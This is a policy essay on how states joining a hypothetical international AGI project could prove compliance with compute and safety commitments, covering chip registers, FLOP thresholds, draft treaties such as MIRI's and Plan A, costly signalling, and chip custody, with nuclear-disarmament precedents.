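# Verifiable safety and compute commitments as entry conditions for a joint AGI project

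## What an entrant would promise and what would count as proof

A joint AGI project is a program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work, that several governments own or oversee. Under several proposals, a group of founding members would start the project, write its rules, and let other states in later, with more access for those that accept more restrictions. Membership comes in tiers, each with its own duties and privileges. The privileges include use of the project's models, permission to buy chips, votes, and perhaps eventually a copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that let anyone who copies them run it. An entrant is a state that wants to join, or a member that wants to move to a higher tier. Before granting any of these privileges, founding members would want to know whether the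 entrant has done what it promised.

No joint AGI project exists as of December 2026. The closest is probably the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory that seven European states launched with the European Commission on 2 December. The launch announcement, Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), gives starting resources of more than €1 billion and a plan for 100 million hours a year on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. That equals about 11,400 GPUs running continuously. The consortium behind the laboratory is to be open to other states, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, but the founders have yet to create its legal entities. The laboratory's research aims (models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation) do not amount to an AGI program.

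Other groupings are further off. In November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains, but they did not agree to build anything together. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) describes the declaration as a shared security framework against theft and smuggling. Washington and Beijing did not yet have even a working emergency channel for reporting serious AI incidents, which officials had discussed in September.

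### An imagined entrant and its five promises

Suppose the project exists and a mid-sized state applies to join. It has 500,000 H100-equivalents in data centers on its own territory, where its national laboratory trains advanced models. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The state's government and companies also rent computing abroad, from providers that answer to other governments. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10,000 H100-equivalents with about 10 megawatts of power, so the domestic chips would draw about 500 megawatts. It also cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If each of those counts as one H100, a rough assumption, the state has about one in forty.

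Such a state could make one or more of five commitments: to declare its computing power, to track its chips, to stop training frontier models in its national program, to regulate its AI developers, and to protect model weights. The first three concern computing power, or "compute". The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the reasons for starting with compute. Frontier AI requires it, large amounts take up visible space, and inspectors can measure it. Its owner can keep others from using it, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. One manufacturer, TSMC, also makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

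A declaration is the state's formal account of its chips, data centers and training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) would have owners declare which large clusters they have, and users declare what they ran on them, including weights, training data and code. Nobody would give a rival unprotected access to what they ran, so the paper proposes passing that information through hardware that runs an agreed test and reveals little more than the result. An inspector could check the owners' declarations by visiting a data center and counting the chips.

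Tracking chips takes more than counting them, because a count in March does not show where the chips are in April. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes establishing each chip's location once, by inspection or at the factory, and then monitoring it. The simple way to monitor it is with cameras in the data center, and the more advanced way is with a mechanism on the chip that shows roughly where it is by how quickly it responds to servers in different parts of the world. That mechanism relies on a secret key inside the chip, so a state that extracted the key could fake the location.

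The promise to stop frontier training is different because the inspector has to confirm that something did not happen. A frontier training run is one that uses more computation than an agreed threshold, usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting" as a way to check this promise. The data center keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check the register (by re-running some of the work, for example), and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

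If the promise extends to frontier research as well as large training runs, compute accounting will not cover it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 mechanisms that might help, including interviews with researchers, protected channels for whistleblowers, automated code review, and auditors who work full-time inside the laboratory, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. He also reports that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, which is one server's worth, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. He argues, however, that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so researchers trying to advance the frontier eventually need more chips, which makes them easier to detect. The imagined entrant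 could therefore offer decent evidence that its national laboratory has stopped large runs, but much weaker evidence that it has stopped research toward future ones.

The fourth promise is to regulate developers. An inspector can read the entrant's statute, but the statute alone does not show that anyone enforces it. Better evidence would be that a developer notified the regulator before a large run, or that a compute provider turned away a customer who had not notified the regulator. The UN Scientific Advisory Board sketches a similar scheme and adds that external oversight is still needed when developers report on themselves. The inspector may also want to see the safety tests. Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties with this: confirming that the right model is tested, keeping the process secure for both sides, and ensuring that the test measures what it should. They are pessimistic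 about the third because they consider the science of evaluation too young.

Weight security may be the oddest of the five, because a thief who copies weights leaves the original where it was. An inspector can examine locks, networks and access lists, and can ask staff whether anyone follows the rules, but an undisturbed data center is poor evidence that no theft took place. Baker and colleagues do not claim that their framework covers the general cybersecurity of AI companies, but they think whistleblower programs are well suited to revealing whether employees really work under the security practices their employer claims.

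### Correctness, completeness and two kinds of error

Baker and colleagues ask that a declaration be correct and complete. The imagined entrant's list of 500,000 chips is correct if the chips are where the list puts them and do what the entrant says they do. It is complete if the entrant has no other chips and has left out no large job that the listed chips did. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting the listed sites, but to test completeness they have to look at sites that are not on the list, including, for this entrant, data centers in countries that may have made no commitments to the project. The UN Scientific Advisory Board names renting capacity in another jurisdiction as a workaround for checks that rely on the location of hardware.

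"Proof" here means evidence that increases confidence, not mathematical certainty. Scher and Thiergart define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence in another's compliance. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by Chinese and Western authors, also refers to greater confidence that others are keeping shared commitments. Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence as a level that an inspecting party might find sufficient.

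Unless verification is certain, inspectors may pass an entrant that cheated (a missed violation) or accuse one that was honest (a false alarm). Suppose they re-run a sample of the entrant's declared computations and compare the results with the originals. AI computations do not always repeat exactly, so the inspectors must allow some difference between the two. If they allow too little, they flag honest work, and if they allow too much, they pass some dishonest work. With a given method, they can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other.

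The two errors also harm different parties. If the inspectors miss a violation, the founding members have given model access or chips to a cheat. If they raise a false alarm, an honest entrant loses its privileges after closing a program or opening its data centers to inspection, and other candidates will notice. This is a reason to have responses between clearing a member and expelling it. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses to ambiguous findings: asking for clarification, investigating the particular point, demanding more intrusive checks, requiring a temporary pause of the cluster, and imposing a partial penalty.

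### Four things to verify

Baker and colleagues break the whole problem into four subgoals, which they developed from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Applied to the imagined entrant, they are:

1. **Declared uses are as described (1.A).** The national laboratory declares that a cluster spent the summer on a climate model. Did it, or did it train a language model?
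2. **Declared uses have the required properties (1.B).** The laboratory may be entirely honest and still break a rule, for example if it openly declares training data that include prohibited biological sequences.
3. **Known data centers have no unexplained use (2.A).** Every declared job may be real and permitted while the same chips do something else at night.
4. **No hidden data centers exist (2.B).** This takes in undeclared clusters inside known buildings, separate secret sites, and large collections of chips that the entrant has spread over many places.

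If all four hold, the entrant did not use compute on a large scale against the rules. Here, "large scale" means thousands of high-end chips working for several months, and the paper does not claim that its methods would catch much less than that.

The scheme is most useful for finding where an inspection regime is weak. Suppose, using invented numbers, that inspectors would catch a false description 95% of the time, a forbidden property 90%, unexplained use 80%, and a hidden data center 30%. The overall chance of catching a careful cheat is then about 30%, because they will choose the hidden data center. Raising the 95% to 99% would not improve those odds. Baker and colleagues note that a state could also combine small violations under several subgoals, and they suggest stricter limits for each subgoal as a buffer.

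So a good technical result on one subgoal does not settle whether an entrant is compliant. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record what goes in and out of an AI cluster. It addresses subgoals 1.A and 2.A and places undeclared compute, subgoal 2.B, outside its scope. That is a sensible way to divide up research, but a project that admitted the imagined entrant based on such a device alone would not know whether the entrant had more chips in an unlisted warehouse.

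### How many chips a forbidden run needs

How hard any of this is depends heavily on the size of the run that the rules forbid. The number of chips that a run requires is

chips = FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × time)

where peak speed is the most operations a chip can do per second, utilization is the share of that peak which it reaches in practice, and time is the length of the run in seconds. An H100 does about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. At 40% utilization over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), one chip contributes about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Dividing the size of the run by that figure gives the second column below. The last column shows how long the run would take if the imagined entrant could put its entire stock to work on it at the same efficiency.

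| Training run | H100s needed over 100 days | Approximate power | Time on all 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 290 MW | 58 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 29 MW | 6 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 3 MW | 14 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.3 MW | 83 minutes |

Published proposals for international limits put the prohibited level anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and the table covers that range. Violating a limit of 10^27 FLOP would take more than half of the imagined entrant's 500,000 chips, while violating a limit of 10^24 FLOP would take only 290.

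This affects the search for hidden sites first. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centers stay mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to conceal them, and that detection gets much harder below that size, though they acknowledge that the figure rests on a single open analysis. A secret 10^27 run on one site would need far more chips than that, and a 10^24 run far fewer. Runs between those sizes may be harder to detect than the table suggests, because it assumes that a run takes 100 days. A state willing to wait a full year could do the 10^27 run with about 79,000 chips. It could also divide a run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart worry that advances in distributed training will let several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips work as one. Six such groups, each drawing about 5 megawatts, would be enough for a 10^26 run in 100 days.

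The threshold matters just as much inside the declared data centers. In a year, at 40% utilization, the imagined entrant's chips perform about 6.3 × 10^27 operations. If the inspectors' accounting is accurate to within 1%, also an invented figure, about 6 × 10^25 FLOP could go unexplained. That is only 6% of a 10^27 run, so the inspectors can be fairly confident that no undeclared run of that size took place, but it is enough for about sixty runs of 10^24. Baker and colleagues similarly warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may fail to distinguish small violations from statistical noise. A low threshold therefore requires much more precise accounting, which means more intrusive inspections or more false alarms.

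### Why a fixed threshold gets weaker

Even a high, well-checked FLOP threshold that captures the dangerous models today will not capture them for long, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates of this trend. The estimate for language models, based on 231 models from 2012 to 2023, is that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

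The 10^27 FLOP run uses 290,000 chips. If that halving time held, a developer could reach the same performance with about 40,000 chips two years later, and with 10,000, the size at which hidden sites become hard to find, after roughly three years and five months. Reaching 10,000 would take under two years at the fast end of the interval and nearly six at the slow end. The imagined entrant could keep its promise never to exceed 10^27 FLOP throughout, and by the end train models much more capable than any the founding members had in mind when they wrote the rule.

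The 8.4-month figure is uncertain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed key innovations one at a time from small models and found that these explained a gain of less than 10 times. Further innovations from the literature contributed less than another factor of 10. Most of the remaining gain seems to come from algorithms whose advantage grows with the size of the run. If so, small clusters do not get the full benefit of progress at the frontier, and training runs shrink toward undetectable sizes more slowly than the simple halving implies. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates how much capability rises each year on a fixed training budget, finds rates from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its own scale, with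 a median of about 0.4. Because these rates vary sixteenfold, any treaty that schedules future thresholds should also provide for revising them.

It is clearer that the compute limit will have to fall than how quickly it will. Baker and colleagues think it is probably unviable to prevent violations at a specific level of compute or capability indefinitely. They propose focusing verification on the frontier while states prepare defenses against the capabilities that will later spread. The project must therefore keep revising the limit in its entry condition. Each reduction brings more of the entrant's ordinary computing under inspection and moves the smallest forbidden training runs closer to the sizes that inspectors are likely to miss.

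## What draft agreements would require of joining states

No joint AGI project exists, so the only entry terms available for study are in drafts by people outside government. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is the closest to the case of a state joining such a project. It proposes that the United States and eight partners found "Intelsat for AGI", named after the intergovernmental satellite organization, and then invite others to join. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), instead proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China stop everyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), possibly for decades. It mentions a globally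 monitored development project only as one possible condition for lifting the ban.

Plan A falls somewhere in between. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends it in the scenario *AI 2040*, in which Washington and Beijing control AI development together and delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the terms. The blog's author wrote some of the plan's text but speaks only for himself.

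Drafts like these show what their designers think a safe arrangement needs, but they are poor evidence of what a state would sign. The designers mostly admit this. Forethought expects to be wrong about the specifics. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not exist and call their numbers guesses. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that its authors are not policymakers and do not know international law well.

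### How much training a state would give up

Under Forethought's treaty text, a member may train a model using more than 10^27 FLOP only if the project approves the run and the member accepts oversight to verify that the model is not acquiring the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. Forethought's summary of the same proposal is stricter because it has members ban all frontier training runs outside the project. In the detailed proposal, members instead stop training frontier models "for AI R&D".

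Under the treaty text, the imagined entrant could keep its national laboratory open but would need permission to exceed 10^27 FLOP, whereas under the summary the laboratory's frontier program would close. Compliance with the treaty text is also harder to check than it looks, because inspectors would have to judge what a model can do as well as how much computation went into it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the science of evaluation is ready for that.

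Scher and colleagues set their ban a thousand times lower, at 10^24 FLOP, which the entrant's chips could perform in 83 minutes. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval, and the same chips could reach the bottom of that range in 50 seconds. The draft also bans further training above 10^23 FLOP for models that already exist when the agreement starts. The main limit is slightly below the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, so the entrant would be giving up new general models even at that level. The draft makes exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

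The draft also restricts research, including work on better training methods for general models, training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. It does so because any fixed threshold weakens as the computation needed for a given capability falls. Scher and colleagues use a steep estimate of that decline, threefold each year.

Under Plan A, the United States and China jointly raise a ceiling on capabilities. Before that, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, every country publicly declares its computing infrastructure and new training runs pause worldwide. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they settled for limiting FLOP because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training. If they are right, a state joining Plan A would promise to stay under the ceiling, but inspectors could not reliably tell whether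 a model would exceed it until the training run was over.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that a state could import advanced chips only if an international AI agency had certified its regime for regulating frontier AI. A US-led partnership of allies could meanwhile carry out the frontier training runs. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) focuses more on what states would contribute. "Bridge powers", countries without the scale of the two leading AI powers, would pool specialized data, expert labeling and digital infrastructure. A project can check such contributions when they arrive, but it learns very little from them about what a state does with its other computers.

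### What would count as proof

Forethought's draft has a status for countries that stay outside the project but behave acceptably. To be "in good standing", a non-member must "verifiably" not have tried to train a model above 10^27 FLOP without permission, and must not have attacked members, by cyberattack or otherwise. The draft does not specify how to verify this. It provides for no chip register or inspections of non-members, and gives no date from which the record counts. The word "tried" makes verification harder, because it might cover a run that the state abandoned after a week, or a cluster that it built for a forbidden run and never used. The detailed proposal only requires the country to agree to stop, which is a promise about the future and much easier to give.

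Under the draft, good standing requires two-thirds of the vote, and the founding members hold 67% of the equity on which votes depend. Without an agreed test, those governments would decide what counts as proof.

The MIRI draft is far more specific. A state that signed it would have 120 days to find every cluster on its territory above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centers could stay where they are and in private hands, but small clusters might have to move. The state would have to submit a register of chip locations, types, quantities, serial numbers where available, and the connections between chips, and update it at least every 90 days. Before moving any chips, it would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as working until the coalition's technical body had arranged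 certification of its destruction.

Inspectors would then monitor how the chips are used, through cameras, power measurements and re-runs of declared work. Before a training run of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, the state would give them supervised access to all the code and data. On-site inspectors from both the US and China would have to approve the run in writing.

Perhaps the harshest provision is the MIRI rule that a state must switch off any hardware for which the technical body decides current methods cannot provide enough assurance. A joining state that has done nothing wrong could therefore lose the use of its hardware because inspection technology is immature. Baker and colleagues would instead start with a request for clarification when a finding is ambiguous. Under the MIRI draft, the coalition would also assume that any unauthorized development that breaks the training limits aims at superintelligence,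 whatever the developer says it was for.

The number 16 follows from the training limits. At 50% utilization and with low-precision arithmetic, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a cluster too small to require registration is of little use for a forbidden run. Scher and colleagues concede that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and that the search may not give enough assurance if a state deliberately undermines it, since the state's own police and regulators do much of the searching. To address this completeness problem, they rely partly on foreign intelligence and short-notice inspections.

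Military and intelligence data centers face less strict terms, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues note that other parties may think this unfair.

Plan A's inspection terms resemble the MIRI draft's but put more emphasis on the supply chain. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists them. Chip factories, their customers and the data centers that host the chips must all register with their government and submit to inspection. Buyers need permission to resell chips. Data centers must be very secure against cyberattack. Those that train models must also publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and let someone confirm that they are running the code they claim to run.

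The plan is much vaguer about states other than the two leaders. They agree to follow the rules, and in return they receive data centers, access to AI and a share of future wealth. Astral Codex Ten calls their participation "a nice gesture" because no other country can do much with AI. That seems inconsistent with the designers' concern about the 1.5% of existing chips they think they might fail to locate, since the imagined entrant alone has roughly 2.5% of the world's frontier chips.

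| Draft, and the state's status | Duty | Threshold | Proof | Consequence of breach or refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI, member | Obtain approval for larger runs and accept oversight | 10^27 FLOP | Oversight of whether the model could automate AI research; no stated method | A matter for a two-thirds vote |
| Intelsat for AGI, non-member in good standing | Attempt no larger run without permission; no aggression against members | 10^27 FLOP | A "verifiable" record; no stated method | Exclusion from AI-related trade |
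| MIRI agreement, party | Stop large runs, register and consolidate chips, restrict research | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, approval above 10^22; register above 16 H100-equivalents | Chip register, on-site inspectors, monitoring of chip use, interviews with researchers | Diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then disruption of the program; a presumption against chip sales to non-parties |
| Plan A, other states | Follow the rules of the US–China regime | A capability ceiling that rises over time | Inspection of chip makers, buyers and data centers; checks on the code | A halt to the chips by the US or China |
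| Certified regulation, chip importer | Regulate frontier developers | Rules tied to computing power | A certificate from an international agency | No imports of advanced chips |

### After the state has joined

Most of these consequences affect access to chips, so they give a state a reason to comply only as long as it needs more of them. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join their agreement, build its own chip supply chain and then withdraw. Chips last a few years, but a factory can keep producing them for many. Under their agreement, a party can normally expect approval to buy AI chips, but not the equipment for making them. The United States and China must both approve equipment purchases, after assessing the risk that the buyer diverts the equipment or leaves the agreement. Even a party with a perfect inspection record could therefore be refused.

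The duties can also change after entry. The Intelsat project may change its 10^27 threshold as algorithms improve. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change the training limits immediately if delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. Some power like this is unavoidable if thresholds have to fall over time. But it means a state's legislature would be ratifying a procedure more than a particular number, and the state may have little say in that procedure.

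### Objections to Plan A

Plan A has drawn the most public criticism, including the complaint that it lacks such a procedure. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* takes an example from the scenario itself. In 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. The critique argues that a treaty should leave less room for such contests, especially a treaty that lets each side shut down the other's computing.

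One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better design, but that transparency and mutual vulnerability already improve on the status quo. The critic answered that governments would not sign without more structure, because they would be accepting a definite danger to their economies in exchange for protection from an uncertain one. This seems right, and it applies more strongly to a joining state. The United States and China can at least deter each other, but under the terms Astral Codex Ten describes, the imagined entrant would have chips that either country could halt and no way to halt theirs.

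The same critic doubts that China will feel it needs a deal, since the gap in AI models is perhaps eight months and China leads in much of manufacturing. The plan's author accepted that China would have less reason to agree if it caught up, and added that the party falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal than the leader. If so, states that join late may accept heavier duties than the founding members would, because they are in a weaker position rather than because they believe in the terms.

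Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, disputes the claim that the deal is "trustless", meaning safe for each side even if the other is trying to cheat, because the parties would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes. He adds that the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology could be ready in one or two years. Even by that estimate, a joining state could not supply the proof that Plan A demands today.

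Several critics called chip registration "Orwellian". Astral Codex Ten replies that the United States already regulates medicines such as Xanax this way, with registered factories, inspections and a record of each sale, and has not become a police state. A chip expert, an AI model and the blog's author each guessed how burdensome the rules would be. Their guesses put the chip industry between the 75th and 97th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden, up from between the 20th and 60th. Ordinary buyers would notice little, because an H100 costs about $40,000 and laptops contain nothing comparable. However, the plan allows for limits on consumer hardware, or a redesign of its chips, if production heads toward twice today's level.

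This is a persuasive answer to the objection about registering chips, but *Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a separate worry about the data that passes through them. Under Plan A, governments could physically tap the data centers that run AI models and read the traffic as plain text, in a world where most business and politics depends on those models. The plan reserves some computing for services that keep no record of users' requests, but the critic says it caps the fully private share at 100,000 H100-equivalents, about a millionth of the total. The plan's author replied that the alternatives would be worse for privacy, except perhaps a complete and permanent pause in AI development, and that Plan A would still work with a much larger private share and without its ban on training new open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). A joining state could therefore hand over a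 full chip register, which would not expose anyone's conversations, and negotiate separately over how much of the traffic foreign inspectors may read.

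## Signalling theory and the transfer of chips to international custody

A chip register would show founding members what chips an entrant owns, but not what it intends to do with them. To remove doubts about its intentions, an entrant could place the chips in international custody, where an international body, rather than the contributing state, controls the chips and their use. That would be expensive, which is much of the point, because a state that secretly planned to build AGI by itself would presumably mind losing its chips more than a state with no such plan. Political scientists call such an act a costly signal, and they have worked out fairly precisely when it should convince others.

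### Why a signal must cost a deceiver more

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their commitments believable. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops, or tie their own hands by arranging for domestic audiences to punish them if they fail to follow through. A transfer of chips could do both. The entrant loses computing time from the first day, whatever happens later. If its parliament has also publicly ratified the transfer, a government that tried to take the chips back would have to justify the decision to the public, though it would face less pressure to do so in a country without a free press or real elections.

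Fearon's examples come from threats and crises. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, addresses something closer to the entrant's problem of persuading others that it is harmless. His central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The gesture must be large enough to deter a hostile state from making it, but not a benign one. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts, though the participants were not governments.

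Suppose membership of the joint AGI project is worth 8 units to a state. A sincere state would lose 4 units by handing over all its chips, because it would give up some ordinary computing. A deceiver would lose 12, because it would also give up the secret training program it was counting on.

| State | Value of membership | Cost of the transfer | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 8 | 4 | +4 |
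| Deceiver that hands over everything | 8 | 12 | −4 |
| Deceiver that keeps hidden chips | 8 | 3 | +5 |

If nobody can hide chips, only the sincere state makes the transfer. Founding members who began by thinking the entrant as likely to be sincere as not would now be sure of it. The signal works because

cost to a sincere state < value of membership < cost to a deceiver

But a deceiver that hands over the chips it has declared and hides others loses only 3. Both kinds of state now make the transfer, so the founding members are again left with even odds that a state making it is honest. The deceiver even gains slightly more from joining than the honest state does.

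Custody therefore depends on an inventory complete enough that a state should expect to lose by hiding chips. Suppose inspectors find hidden chips with probability p, and a state that is caught loses its membership, the chips in custody and the hidden ones. The deceiver's expected gain is 5(1 − p) − 12p, which is negative once p exceeds about 29%. The rule for returning chips matters as much as the inspections, because if the project instead returned the chips and only expelled the state, the expected gain would be 5(1 − p), which is positive at any chance of detection below 100%.

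These numbers are invented, and they are based on an assumption that could be wrong, that how much a state loses by giving up chips depends mainly on its intentions. A sincere state whose banks and hospitals run on its chips might well lose more than a deceiver with hardly any AI industry. In that case, the same entry condition would exclude the sincere state and admit the deceiver.

Letting the honest state recover some of the cost of its signal can help it. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two mechanisms to Fearon's: installment costs, which a state continues to incur after sending the signal, and reducible costs, which it incurs at the start but can later offset. In Quek's experiments, each of the four mechanisms could improve credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low. This favors custody over destruction, because a state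 that complies could regain the use of chips it had deposited but not of chips it had destroyed.

Custody might be worthwhile even when it fails as a signal. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars now typically treat commitment and signalling as alternative mechanisms. If membership were worth 13 instead of 8, even a deceiver would hand over everything, and founding members could not tell it from a sincere state. But the deceiver could not train with the chips in custody. Hidden chips would undermine this benefit as well as the signal.

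### Who holds, pays for and uses the chips

"Custody" could mean at least four arrangements, and each puts different parties at risk. The table shows how each would apply to the imagined entrant's 500,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost about $20 billion at $40,000 apiece.

| Form of custody | Who can seize the chips | Who pays | Who uses them meanwhile | Return if accession fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
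| Physical shipment abroad | The country that hosts the new site | Somebody must build and power a 500-megawatt site | The project, or the entrant by remote access | Freight back, then checks for tampering |
| Sealed sites on national soil | The entrant | The entrant pays for power, the international body for guards and seals | Nobody if the chips are off; the entrant if the seals only prevent changes | The body removes its seals |
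| Transfer of title | Whoever controls the building | The body, if it buys the chips; otherwise the entrant bears the loss | The entrant, under a lease | A buy-back clause |
| Shared control over operation | The entrant physically, but it cannot run them without the body's consent | The entrant, plus a joint budget for the locks | The entrant, for jobs that both approve | The body gives up its key |

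Physically shipping the chips protects founding members best against the entrant, but it leaves the entrant vulnerable to whoever hosts the site. An international body has no territory, so the host would probably be a founding member or a country friendly to one. Moving some 62,500 eight-chip servers would also be slow, and they would sit idle unless a building and a power supply were ready.

Sealed sites put the other parties at risk instead, because the entrant's soldiers could enter within an hour. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which uses monitored facilities, is closest to this arrangement. Owners could keep using existing AI there, so monitoring starts with distinguishing between running old models and training new ones. Scher and colleagues also suggest attracting reluctant states with security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

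Transferring title alone would help the international body in court or against the entrant's creditors, but it would not stop a government that had decided to break the treaty. It is most useful when combined with one of the other forms, because it establishes in advance who is entitled to the chips after a breach.

Shared control would burden a sincere entrant least, because its approved work would continue as before, but it would burden a deceiver considerably. In theory, it is the best of the four options. It also depends most on locks that can withstand a state with physical possession of the chips, good engineers and years to work on them.

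Accession might fail because the founding members vote no, because the entrant changes its mind, or because inspectors catch it cheating. An honest entrant needs its chips back in the first two cases, but in the worked example a cheating entrant must lose them. If the founding members decided which case applied, they would have a $20 billion incentive to claim a breach, so the treaty would need an arbiter that neither side controls.

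### Old chips are a cheap gift

Unlike gold in a vault, AI chips become obsolete during ten years of negotiation. Suppose a given chip becomes half as useful for frontier work every year. After two years, the deceiver loses only 3 by giving up its chips, down from 12 and the same as if it had hidden most of them, while membership is still worth 8. A state could use its chips for their best two years, hand them over publicly, and spend the savings on new ones.

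The entrant's share of the world's computing power would shrink as well. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes, for modelling purposes, that installed compute doubles every six months. If the world's stock of frontier chips grew that fast, the entrant's 500,000 chips would fall from about one in forty to about one in 650 within two years. The real rate may be slower, but a pledge to hand over a fixed number of chips loses its meaning at any plausible rate.

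The project could instead ask for a share of the entrant's capacity at any given time, including whatever it buys after joining. In Quek's terms, this would turn a sunk cost into an installment cost. The rule for failed accession would also have to change, because an honest state that deposited new chips and got the same ones back four years later would have lost most of their value. It should receive equivalent capacity at the time of return, or money. It would then also not have to trust hardware that foreigners had held for years.

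### What happened to warheads and uranium

States have handed over strategic material before, but never chips. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory. Moscow kept control of the launch codes, so Ukraine had something like physical possession without operational control. In January 1994, Ukraine signed a statement with Russia and the United States in which it agreed to send the warheads to Russia in exchange for fuel for its nuclear power stations and American help with dismantling. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain also promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

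The exchange of fuel for warheads fared very differently from Russia's promise about the borders. Within the first ten months, Russia was to deliver fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium and Ukraine was to send at least 200 warheads, so each side could watch the other perform before going further. Russia could not take back fuel that the reactors had burned, but once Ukraine had sent it the warheads and had nothing left to withhold, Russia could break that promise.

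This affects the value of 8 in the worked example. A sincere state gives up 4 now and receives the 8 over many years, but only if the founding members keep their word. If it puts the chance of that at 40%, membership is worth only 3.2 to it, less than the 4 it would give up, so it stays out. Its refusal would not be evidence of bad intentions. A state that remembers Ukraine would want the privileges in stages, each delivered before the next shipment of chips, and would not want a likely adversary to hold the chips.

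The comparison has limits. Ukraine would have had to spend heavily to maintain the warheads and gain control of them, and nobody knows whether keeping them would have prevented the war. Chips, by contrast, earn money every day. This makes them harder to give up, but it also lets an entrant judge fairly quickly whether the computing time or model access it receives in return is worth as much.

Kazakhstan's experience was happier. In November 1994 an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for perhaps two dozen bombs, from the Ulba metallurgical plant in eastern Kazakhstan to Tennessee. The United States paid for it in money and goods, reportedly worth about $25 million. Kazakhstan had no use for the uranium, whereas a government that wanted a bomb would have prized it, so the gap between the sincere state's cost and the deceiver's was very wide. Kazakh officials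 had also told American diplomats about the stock themselves. An entrant that pointed out a cluster missing from the inspectors' list would do more for confidence in its inventory than one that surrendered only chips everybody knew about. (Libya shipped out its nuclear equipment a decade later, in a rather different bargain.)

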